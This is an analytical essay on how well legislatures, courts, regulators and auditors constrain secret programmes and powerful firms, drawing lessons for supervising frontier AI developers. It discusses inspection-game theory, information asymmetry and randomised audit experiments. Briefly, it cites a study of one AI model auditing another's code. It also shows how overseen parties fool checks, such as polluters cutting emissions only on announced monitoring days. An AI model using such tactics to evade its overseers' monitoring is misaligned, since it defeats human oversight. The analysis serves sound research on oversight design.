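# How Well Civilian Oversight Has Constrained Secret Programmes and Powerful Firms, and What That Implies for Supervising AI Developers

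## What civilian oversight is and how its record can be judged

Civilian oversight means that people who do not run a powerful organisation check what it does. Legislatures, courts and regulators oversee intelligence agencies, weapons programmes and large companies, and company boards oversee the executives they appoint. The organisation being overseen nearly always knows more about its own conduct and technology than its overseers do, and it may know far more when the work is secret.

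Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, now pose a new form of this problem. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in and around the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by the developer's own staff gets none of the user complaints, outside tests and scrutiny from rivals that a product on the market does. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow by default. The question is whether outsiders who know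 less than the developer can still constrain what it does. AI companies offer only a few years of evidence on this, but secret services, weapons laboratories and firms with hidden technology offer decades.

### The overseers and their tools

Definitions of oversight differ mainly in scope. In 1946 the US Congress told its standing committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over how agencies carried out the law, by studying the reports and data that the agencies submitted. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis 2021), a handbook for members of Congress and their staff, suggests that many observers would now find this too narrow. It leans towards the political scientist Joel Aberbach's definition, which covers review of what agencies do and of the programmes they administer, both during implementation and afterwards. An overseer who reads only what the agency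 submits has no independent channel, meaning a source of information that the overseen party does not select, edit or pay for. This weakness in the 1946 wording matters a good deal when the agency is secret.

Oversight also differs from control. DCAF's *Intelligence Oversight* (2022), a guide from the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, defines control as the power to direct an organisation's policies and activities, and oversight as verifying that the organisation obeys its rules. The distinction is less clear in practice, because some overseers can also veto an operation or rewrite the rules. The word "oversight" can also mean a failure to notice something, and Oleszek's *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function* (2004) gives both meanings.

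Five kinds of overseer recur in the record. Legislative committees question officials, vote on budgets and write the laws that bind agencies. Courts judge complaints after the event, and some also authorise searches or surveillance beforehand. Regulators inspect and penalise companies under statutory powers. Boards of directors appoint a company's top executives and can dismiss them. Inspectors general are officials who audit and investigate a US agency from within and report to both its head and Congress.

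Overseers differ in how close they are to the work. A board or an inspector general is close enough to see a lot, but depends on the organisation for staff, papers and goodwill. A court or a legislature is more independent but sees less. DCAF sensibly wants overseers to have access, independence, the discretion to keep secrets and the authority to compel testimony, but more access tends to mean less independence.

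Overseers have four main tools, and the first three are used before, during and after the work. Under prior approval, an act may not go ahead until an overseer has authorised it; a warrant is the usual example. The applicant has to describe its plan in advance, but it writes that description itself. Continuing inspection uses site visits, periodic hearings and regular reports while the work is under way. Kwon and Casper cite US nuclear regulators, who keep inspectors at the plants with real-time access to monitoring data. In an investigation afterwards, overseers reconstruct what happened from files, accounts and sworn witnesses.

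Sanctions are the fourth tool, and without them the others have little force. A legislature can cut a budget, change the law or refuse to confirm a nominee. A regulator can fine a firm or take away its licence, and a board can dismiss the chief executive. An overseer who discovers misconduct but cannot impose a penalty can only publicise it, and in secret matters often cannot do even that. Rules restrict members of Congress who are notified of a covert operation from discussing it even with colleagues, a bind that Oleszek calls a "Catch 22".

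Overseers must also decide when to look. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named the two main approaches. In "police patrol" oversight (here, patrol oversight), the overseer examines a sample of the agency's activities on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight (here, alarm oversight), it waits for a complaint, a leak or an accident. Wilhelm and colleagues class the yearly budget hearings in Congress as patrols. The congressional response to the 2014 disclosure of long waits for care at veterans' hospitals was alarm oversight. Patrols are meant both to detect violations and to discourage them, but their deterrent effect is very hard to observe.

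### Two ways of not knowing

Information asymmetry means that the overseen party knows things about its own conduct or technology that the overseer does not. Suppose a chemical plant has a waste pipe that runs only at night, and nobody has told the inspector that it exists. The asymmetry can also remain after full disclosure. Suppose the plant hands over all its records, including ten thousand pages of sensor readings, and one column of figures shows that a safety valve is corroding. Any engineer at the plant would spot the problem, but the inspector does not, despite having the same figures.

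Hidden facts call for a different remedy from facts that are disclosed but not understood. An overseer needs access to uncover hidden facts, whether through powers of search, protected informants or another independent channel. It needs expertise and time to understand disclosed facts, and demanding more documents can make things worse by making the important information harder to find. Oleszek treats secrecy and complexity as separate constraints on Congress. When he wrote, the United States had 15 intelligence agencies, each with its own rules, culture and capabilities. A legislator needed years to understand their methods, and limits on committee service made it hard to get that time. The foreword to Born and Wills (2012), *Overseeing Intelligence Services*, a toolkit for people who design and staff oversight bodies, states more generally that parliamentarians often lack the time, expertise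 and independence for the job.

Between the two lies an awkward middle case, in which the overseen party will disclose a fact but only in reply to exactly the right question. William Casey, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the 1980s, put this to senators with some candour: "If you don't ask the right questions, you won't get the right answers." A legal power to demand documents does not solve the difficulty, because the overseer has to know what to demand and from whom. (The same trap awaits regulators of AI, on Kwon and Casper's reading of recent laws and bills.)

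Overseers can also benefit from not knowing. DCAF observes that secret work wins few votes, and political leaders sometimes prefer to be able to deny that they knew. The records have much the same gap whether a committee never asked or was deceived when it did, so historians should not assume that concealment caused every failure.

### Three tests of success

Whether an overseer constrained an organisation depends on whether the overseer found out what the organisation was doing, whether the organisation's behaviour changed, and whether the change lasted.

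Whether an overseer passes the test of finding out depends on who made the discovery and when. If a newspaper exposes a programme and a committee then holds hearings, the committee has not passed, however good the hearings were. An overseer who learns of a violation ten years later has passed in a much weaker sense than one who learns in time to prevent harm.

Changed behaviour means that the agency or firm being overseen stopped doing something or did it differently. Hearings, resignations and new statutes do not count by themselves, although overseers naturally report them as achievements. A change that follows an inquiry may also have another cause, as when an agency drops a programme because a war has ended or a technology has become obsolete.

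Durability is the hardest of the three. The owner of the chemical plant can close the night pipe and start sending the waste away by lorry. Limits can also weaken when officials who remember the scandal retire, an emergency makes the old limits seem dispensable, or a new technique falls outside the wording of the rule. DCAF lists this last problem among the standing difficulties of oversight, since intelligence technology can advance faster than overseers' mandates.

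An overseer can pass the first test and fail the second, as in the familiar case of a damning report that changes nothing. It can also pass the second without facing the first, because an owner who expects inspectors may never lay the pipe. All three tests concern only constraint, so an overseer could pass them even if the agency it supervises is bad at its job or the activities it stopped were worth doing.

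### Why the record is biased

The historical record available for these tests is incomplete. Cases fall into four kinds, depending on whether the overseen party broke the rules and whether the facts became known.

| | The facts came out | The facts did not come out |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | A scandal or an enforcement case. Visible, often in great detail. | An undiscovered violation. Invisible. |
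| **No violation** | A justified clean report or a disproved accusation. Visible if someone kept the file and opened it. | Good conduct that nobody checked, some of it owed to fear of the overseer. Invisible. |

The right-hand column is the problem, because an agency that has hidden all its misconduct and an agency that has committed none both leave nothing to observe. A clean inspection report does not settle the matter either, because an inspector who missed a violation writes the same report as one who had none to find.

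Counting scandals is therefore a poor way to compare overseers. Suppose one agency breaks its rules 100 times and its overseer catches one violation in ten, while a second agency breaks its rules 20 times and its overseer catches half. Each agency has ten scandals, although the second has a far better overseer and a fifth of the misconduct. If the first overseer then began catching three violations in ten, the public would see 30 scandals and might well conclude that things were getting worse.

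Successful deterrence leaves even less evidence than successful concealment. Hidden misconduct produces documents and witnesses that may surface decades later, but when an official decides against a violation because an inspector is due, usually nothing is written down.

The record also depends on what people choose to study. Scandals attract inquiries, journalists and historians, while routine oversight is dull and hard to count. Oleszek notes that much of Congress's monitoring happens in hearings, meetings and informal briefings whose main purpose may be something else, and that its effect on the agencies is "often murky". Company incident reports are similarly limited because they record the failure but not the ordinary operations that led up to it, a point Kwon and Casper make about the reporting rules in new AI laws.

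Overseers are also often created in response to scandal. According to the foreword to Born and Wills' toolkit, intelligence oversight in many established democracies developed after the services' activities caused alarm, which led to a period of inquiry and then to new oversight bodies. This makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. If legislatures create overseers when misconduct is unusually bad or unusually visible, some improvement would probably follow anyway, as embarrassed officials become more cautious and the emergency passes, and the new body may be credited with improvement it did not cause.

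Undiscovered violations make oversight look better than it is, while deterrence that nobody sees and the appetite for scandal make it look worse. Nobody knows in general which effect is larger, though there is reason to think the first grows with secrecy. According to Oleszek, the intelligence committees in Congress get little help from interest groups, constituents or the press because security rules keep those groups away from the material. When fewer people can raise an alarm, a year without reported violations is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

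### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Different kinds of evidence have different gaps, so a conclusion supported by several kinds deserves more trust than one based only on famous cases.

Researchers can use theory to study the cases in the table's empty cells. They start from what the overseen party wants and work out what it would reveal, conceal or do under a given rule. This requires assumptions about motives, and they cannot learn from a model how often anything happens.

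Experiments come closest to measuring deterrence. If someone randomly chooses which offices will face an audit, researchers can use the other offices to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred without one. The difference between the groups includes the violations that the prospect of an audit deterred. This method requires a measure of misconduct that does not depend on the audit. It also requires organisations that will accept the experiment, which secret services are unlikely to do.

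Statistical studies cover many legislatures or companies at once, so a single famous scandal doesn't dominate their findings. But cause and effect are harder to separate. A committee may hold many hearings because it is vigilant, or because the agency it oversees behaves badly. Researchers on corporate fraud have also tried to estimate how much of it never comes to light.

Court and compliance records document the routine activity that historians neglect. They usually yield a compliance rate, which is the share of checked acts that followed the rules. A rate of 99 per cent may be impressive or nearly meaningless, depending on how the checkers chose their sample, because it omits acts that nobody logged or checked.

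Case histories show who knew, who asked, who lied, and what finally brought the facts out. Because they can follow an organisation for decades, they are the best evidence on whether a change lasted. But the great majority come from the top left cell of the table, and historians may never write about an overseer that did its job quietly for thirty years.

The first years of overseeing AI companies provide the most direct but most limited evidence. Few of the arrangements are old enough to show whether a change in behaviour has lasted. Much of the information comes from the developers, who often keep the most important facts proprietary, as CADE's summary of the International AI Safety Report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, notes.

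## What theory predicts when the overseen party knows more

Economists treat oversight as a principal-agent problem. A principal gives work to an agent who has its own interests and knows things the principal does not. *Agency Theory*, an article on civilian control of armed forces, uses the example of a car owner and a mechanic. The owner cannot tell whether a repair is necessary, and the mechanic earns more if it is expensive. Generals who advise a government can likewise exaggerate the cost of an operation they would rather avoid.

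Economists call the risk that an agent will depart from the principal's wishes, because the principal cannot see well enough to object, moral hazard. Adverse selection is a separate problem that arises earlier, when the principal is choosing an agent and every candidate has reason to look diligent. A government can rarely choose between armies or intelligence services, so in these bodies adverse selection arises mostly when it promotes people to lead them.

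Scholars disagree about how much control legislators keep over officials who know more than they do. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes two positions. Some scholars assume that officials will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so delegation amounts to abdication. Others point to how much oversight legislators do and assume that it is enough. Both sides assume an answer to the central question of when an overseer who knows less can learn enough to influence what officials do.

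### Who can raise the alarm

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the best-known reason for optimism. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it argues that patrols take a lot of legislators' time and resources, whereas alarms let citizens and interest groups do most of the watching. On this view, legislators are rational to prefer alarms, and a Congress that holds few hearings may still be overseeing well.

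The argument depends on somebody outside the agency noticing the harm, tracing it to the agency, having somewhere to complain and thinking that complaining is worth the trouble. If each condition held half the time, independently of the others, overseers would hear about one harm in sixteen. Secrecy prevents the first condition from being met. A veteran who waits months for a hospital appointment knows about the delay, but a person whose letters an intelligence agency opens usually doesn't know it is happening. Employees may know, but they can lose their careers or be prosecuted for telling anyone.

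Alarms also work less well when the subject is complex. According to *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, politicians can get signals from the media, interest groups and unhappy constituents with little effort, but these signals are coarse, and regulation becomes biased and inconsistent when its subject is much more complex than the signals. An air crash alerts a legislator to a problem without revealing whether the fault lay in the software, the training or the inspections. The case for alarms is therefore strongest for services that the public uses and understands, and weakest for secret technical programmes.

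### Fear of punishment or professional duty

Armed forces are an extreme case, because the agent has weapons as well as expertise. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver models civilian control as a series of choices. Civilians decide how intrusively to monitor, depending on how burdensome monitoring is for them. Officers then decide whether to "work", by doing what the civilians want, or to "shirk". An officer can shirk energetically, by pursuing a policy the civilians did not choose, or quietly, through delay, inflated estimates and leaks. If civilians discover the shirking, they decide whether to punish it.

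The officer has reason to shirk if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection and by the chance that civilians will act on what they find. Suppose an officer expects a 50 per cent chance of detection and, if detected, a 20 per cent chance of punishment. The expected penalty is then only a tenth of the threatened one. Most principal-agent models treat punishment as automatic once shirking is detected, and *Agency Theory* rightly identifies the chance of punishment as Feaver's main addition.

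In this model, civilians can monitor by delegating less, screening the officers they promote, or offering autonomy as a reward for good conduct. They can also rely on the press, think tanks and rival services to raise alarms. Patrols, or regular inspections, are more intrusive, and taking back delegated authority is the most intrusive step.

In Feaver's history, summarised in Owens's *Civilian Rumsfeld* (2003), officers' obedience depended on whether they expected to be punished for shirking. Civilians and officers disagreed widely during the Cold War, yet officers mostly did what civilians wanted. President Truman, though unpopular, had dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a hero, and other officers took note. In the 1990s civilians monitored the military intrusively, but it shirked more, partly because officers did not expect President Clinton to punish them. If Feaver is right, closer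 monitoring achieves little when the people being monitored don't expect to be punished.

That leaves open when civilians will punish. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare MacArthur's insubordination with General Colin Powell's successful resistance to Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They conclude that punishment depends on how much the issue matters and on whether the civilian has military support for punishing. Two cases can suggest this rule but are too few to establish it. If the rule holds, the overseen party can influence whether it is punished, which is a problem for any overseer.

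Samuel Huntington's older theory, from *The Soldier and the State* (1957), relies on professional norms. Under what he called objective control, civilians set policy and leave military matters to officers, who in return stay out of politics and obey any legitimate government. He held that officers obey because they see themselves as professionals, and that civilian meddling leads to failure on the battlefield. In a 2021 essay that the National Defense University reprints for senior officers, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn write that military schools still teach this as the "normal" theory, while civilians generally act on a very different one.

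Critics say Huntington's argument is circular because he defines a professional officer partly by obedience and then uses professionalism to explain obedience. *Agency Theory* offers a solution. If officers obey in exchange for autonomy, the argument is no longer circular, though it is then quite close to Feaver's. The historical objections are harder to answer. Huntington thought the United States would have to become more conservative to get through the Cold War, but it prevailed while becoming more liberal. Owens notes that Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt interfered constantly in military operations and won their wars. Objective control also has an obvious drawback for overseers of secret work, who learn least about whatever they have agreed to leave to the professionals.

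Jeff Donnithorne's *Four Guardians* (2018) criticises Feaver for different reasons, arguing that he fails to separate advising on a policy from carrying it out, asks whether officers comply but not how, and treats four services with different cultures as a single agent. In Donnithorne's own account, summarised in *Principled Agents*, each service interprets ambiguous policy through its culture. An officer who falls short on an impossible order has not necessarily shirked. Donnithorne also observes that officers bargain in advance over "implementation slack", meaning how much freedom they will have and how closely civilians will monitor them once the policy is settled. An agency may therefore secure its freedom before any inspection begins.

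The US Army strategist Jim Golby replies in The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Four Guardians* that senior officers sometimes try to avoid missions they dislike, and that a service's principles may be wrong. He adds that Donnithorne's cases illustrate the theory without really testing it, and that the book never reconciles Feaver's view of officers as self-interested with its own view that culture guides them. These objections are fair, but they don't refute the distinction between advising and implementing. An overseer who checks only whether an agency followed its orders won't notice if the agency shaped those orders through its advice.

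Feaver limits his theory to countries where the armed forces accept that civilians may punish them. It does not cover an organisation that rejects its overseer's authority altogether.

### The inspection game

Feaver's officers respond to the chance of detection. In the inspection game, a standard model in game theory, that chance depends on the inspector's incentives. Suppose the overseen party gains g from a violation and loses s if the inspector catches it. Each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by c, and each catch raises it by L. If there is a violation, an inspection detects it with probability d. The average payoffs are as follows, with the overseen party's first.

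| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Party violates** | g − d·s ; d·L − c | g ; 0 |
| **Party complies** | 0 ; −c | 0 ; 0 |

As long as d is high enough, no fixed choice is stable. If the inspector always inspected, the party would comply and the inspections would waste money. If the inspector then stopped, the party would start violating again. So each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

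Let i be the share of occasions on which the inspector inspects and v the share on which the party violates. Violating brings the party g − i·d·s on average and complying brings it nothing, so the two are equal when i = g/(d·s). Inspecting brings the inspector v·d·L − c on average, which equals zero when v = c/(d·L). Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's gains and losses. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, derive the same result for an inspector who never misses a violation.

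Take g = 1, s = 10, c = 2 and L = 20.

| Chance of detection per inspection (d) | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Undetected violations per 100 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 45 |
| Below 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 100 |

Deterrence fails below d = 0.1 because, even if the party is sure to be inspected, the average penalty for violating is less than the gain of 1. With these numbers, inspection also stops being worthwhile below that point, so the inspector stops inspecting.

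An overseer could easily miss the difference between the first row and the third. In both, the share of inspections that find a violation is v·d, which equals c/L, or 10 per cent. An inspector who catches every violation and one who misses four in five would each report that 90 per cent of inspections found no violation, although the true violation rates are 10 and 50 per cent. The weaker inspector would also report five times as many violations, because they inspect five times as often.

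If a legislature doubles the penalty s to 20, the inspection rate halves and the violation rate does not change. Tsebelis (1989) made this point in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, criticising analysts who treat the chance of detection like the chance of rain, even though inspectors respond to what the other side is likely to do. A harsher penalty can still reduce violations if the old one was too small to deter anybody and inspection is worthwhile for the inspector.

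A laboratory experiment only partly supported the prediction about penalties. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people at the University of Leipzig play as either potential thieves or inspectors. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. The model predicts that the higher penalty will cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and leave thefts at 50 per cent. Inspections fell, but by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. The researchers conclude that people anticipate one another's choices less thoroughly than the model assumes. The fall in inspections should still concern legislators who raise fines.

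Field research on ordinary crime also supports improving detection over increasing severity. Durlauf and Nagin find little evidence that harsher punishment deters strongly, but substantial evidence that more certain punishment does. The trade-off between severity and detection can arise even when both players are AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write code and another to audit it. They point out that stronger penalties for the coding model weaken the auditor's incentive to check its work, and they adjusted both models' rewards during training to manage this.

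An inspector can do better by committing in advance to an inspection rate, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. If d = 1, a believable promise to inspect on 11 per cent of occasions makes compliance the better choice for the inspected party every time. If d = 0.2, the promised rate has to exceed 50 per cent. Harsher penalties do help here, because they reduce the inspection rate needed. The promise is hard to keep because inspections that never find anything soon look like a waste of money. A law that requires them regardless can help.

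The overseen party may also doubt that the inspector can keep a commitment to audit. In the model of *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm does not know whether its inspector has the capacity to audit and learns about it from whether audits happen. A few missed visits could therefore greatly weaken deterrence.

### When two channels are really one

Overseers often try to raise the chance of detection by adding another source of information. Suppose two channels each catch 30 per cent of violations. If they are independent, both miss a violation with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, so together they catch 51 per cent. If both rely on the same briefing from the agency, they catch the same violations, and the total stays at 30 per cent. With the numbers above, and assuming the extra channel costs nothing, the violation rate would be about 20 per cent with independent channels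 and 33 per cent with the shared briefing.

Repeating an audit helps less when the company can influence which controls the auditor checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in a checked control 80 per cent of the time. One audit has a 32 per cent chance of catching a given deficiency, and three yearly audits together have a 69 per cent chance. That calculation assumes that each audit checks a new random selection of controls. If the company steers the auditor towards the same 8 controls each year, the audits will never find a deficiency in the other 12.

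### Why a tougher board may hear less

Unlike the overseen party in the inspection game, the chief executive in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) has information he can volunteer. His directors both advise and monitor him, and they depend on him for information about the firm. If he shares it, he gets better advice, but the directors also understand the firm's options better and become more likely to overrule him. A more independent board intervenes more readily, so an executive who values control may tell it less.

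The executive's change from sharing information to withholding it is abrupt. Let A be the improvement in advice from sharing, r the uncertainty that remains after the advice, b the value the executive places on control, and I the board's independence, which runs from 0 to 1. Sharing raises the chance that the board takes over by I·r. When b is greater than r, the executive shares if I is at most A/(r·(b − r)) and withholds above that. The more he values control, the lower this threshold is.

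Adams and Ferreira assume that a board cannot get information by threatening to punish an executive who withholds it, because directors spend little time in the firm and may not know what information they need. The senators who oversaw William Casey's CIA had the same problem.

Independence without better access to information is therefore not enough to improve governance. Shareholders in the model may choose a friendlier board, and if the executive is the only informed party often enough, they always choose one he will talk to. That should trouble anyone overseeing secret work, where the gap in knowledge is largest. But these shareholders want profits, and they will accept weaker monitoring in return for good advice. A public overseer meant to prevent abuse gains much less from having the executive confide in it.

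Adams and Ferreira also consider having one board advise and a separate supervisory board monitor, as some European companies do. The executive talks freely to his advisers as long as they don't pass on what he says to the supervisory board. The supervisory board can then be fully independent without making the advice worse, but an executive who values control highly will tell it nothing, so it needs an independent source of information.

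### Predictions that evidence could refute

The argument about alarms would be much weaker if outside complaints exposed violations in secret programmes about as often as in public services. To check this, researchers need an estimate of the violations nobody reported.

Feaver and Huntington disagree about things historians can observe. Feaver's account would be weakened if officers who strongly disagreed with civilians, and expected no punishment, regularly obeyed anyway. Huntington's would be weakened if intrusive monitoring improved obedience without harming performance. But Feaver counts honour among an officer's preferences, so a determined defender of his account could attribute any surprising obedience to honour. The test is fair only if researchers measure officers' preferences before observing their behaviour.

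The inspection game's strict claim about penalties has already failed in laboratory experiments. Its claim that better detection reduces violations can still be tested in randomised trials, but not by measuring the share of inspections that find a violation, because in the model that share stays the same when detection improves.

Researchers can test whether two channels are independent by comparing the violations each one reveals. If there are 100 violations and each channel reveals 30, independent channels should reveal about 9 of the same violations, while channels that share a briefing will reveal the same 30. An overseer might take this complete agreement as proof that little remains hidden, even though neither channel has revealed the other 70.

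Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be difficult to test how much executives tell their boards. They think researchers could, in principle, test how board independence varies with the value executives place on control. Statistical studies of outside directors provide only indirect evidence about the model, because a board that failed to stop a fraud may or may not have known about it.

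## Experiments on inspections and audits

The inspection game predicts that people break fewer rules when inspectors are more likely to catch them. Ordinary inspection records are a poor test of this, because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Such workplaces tend to be more dangerous, and their injuries often fall after a bad spell even without an inspection. Choosing workplaces to inspect at random removes both problems.

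Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the other firms, annual injuries at the inspected firms fell 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims fell 26 per cent. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

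The team counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries because the firm records more of them. In the late 1980s, after federal regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, the reported injury rates of very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

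The inspections had no detectable effect on employment, payroll or sales, although the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out an 8 per cent fall. Levine also points out that the method does not measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces. If that threat had already made both groups of firms more careful, the comparison would not capture that effect.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

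Cal/OSHA's inspectors worked for the state, but in many fields the organisation being checked hires its own checker, as Facebook did when it paid for an assessment of its privacy practices. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when that arrangement changes. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and studied 473 plants with high pollution potential, most of them textile factories.

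Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required such plants to hire a certified auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and send the results to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years running and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

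In 2009 the researchers randomly moved about half the plants to a reformed system for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20 per cent of readings without warning |
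| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants with ordinary audits, without telling the auditors that this might happen. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, and placed 73 per cent just below it, at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. The colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. Many auditors had apparently written down a number that would pass without attracting attention.

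The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some cheating continued. Auditors still put 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14 per cent. Some firms audited both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants where the reforms had changed their incentives. Better auditors taking the new work therefore cannot explain the improvement.

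The reform also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams a litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

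Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity more than 70 per cent of the time when readings exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when they were below one and a half times the limit. A mild offender therefore risked little by reporting honestly, much as Feaver's model of military obedience would predict.

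The average also depends heavily on a few plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together and had too few plants to test each one alone. They also expected the reforms to depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone re-checks the readings. Without re-checks, a well-paid auditor can take a bribe on top of the fee. And an auditor assigned at random still won't take proper measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

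The evidence on two of the components is weaker. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Auditors who had recently had a surprise re-check at an ordinary plant also reported more accurately at ordinary plants afterwards. But the experiment did not randomise the timing of the bonus, and the researchers call the evidence on re-checks tentative. The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package, but not for central payment alone.

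It also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. A 2026 conference paper on China, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describes a related danger. Outside firms run the pollution monitoring stations in Chinese cities, and the assignment of firms to cities is unrelated to a city's economy or environment. Some cities then sign other contracts with their assigned firm, and air pollution drops around the time of signing. Cities sign these extra contracts under officials young enough for promotion, but not under those aged 58 or over. If the paper is right to treat this as capture, an organisation that cannot choose its checker can still compromise the checker's independence by offering it other business.

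### Auditors or villagers

Overseers can also rely on a project's intended beneficiaries to monitor it. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared this approach with government audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money, typically about $8,800.

Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100 per cent in 283 villages, which learned of it after their budgets were fixed but before construction began. Auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Officials who had stolen money rarely faced prosecution, but they might have to return it in public.

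Separately, he tried to strengthen the villagers' own monitoring, which resembles alarm oversight. In some villages his team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. In others it added an anonymous comment form, and a member of the team summarised the replies at the meeting.

To measure theft, engineers cut ten samples out of each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals any. On average, about 24 per cent of the money that villages claimed to have spent was missing.

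The audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Almost 20 per cent of spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was certain, perhaps because most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and few would have supported a prosecution. Officials in these villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives. They may have replaced one form of corruption with another that auditors were less likely to penalise.

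Invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40 per cent, but neither they nor the comment forms measurably reduced missing spending overall. Invitations did reduce missing wages, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost. Workers know whether they were paid and have a good reason to complain if they weren't, whereas a villager who checks the depth of the gravel does so mostly for other people's benefit. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village officials could otherwise steer them towards their supporters.

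Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and reached a more favourable view of monitoring by villagers. They found that the invitations and comment forms had a large effect in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared where an audit was also under way. They attribute this to people taking less trouble to watch officials when a credible auditor is coming. If so, patrols such as audits can weaken alarms such as comment forms, and an overseer who uses both may gain less than expected. This claim rests on a reanalysis of a single trial, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

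### When everyone knows the schedule

Olken's audits worked even though he announced them months in advance. Roads are unusually well suited to announced audits, because an auditor who arrives later can still detect that a builder left out gravel. The timing of a measurement matters much more for air pollution, which leaves no such trace.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has let many air monitoring stations measure particles on only one day in six, because daily measurement costs about twice as much. For years it published the dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these stations, including on days when they were off. Comparing monitored and unmonitored days is close to an experiment, because few other influences on air quality follow a six-day cycle.

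Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when the county's readings had been above the annual legal standard in the previous month, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day. When a station closed, pollution rose on its former measuring days and the gap disappeared. Someone had apparently been reducing pollution on monitored days, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner during emissions tests.

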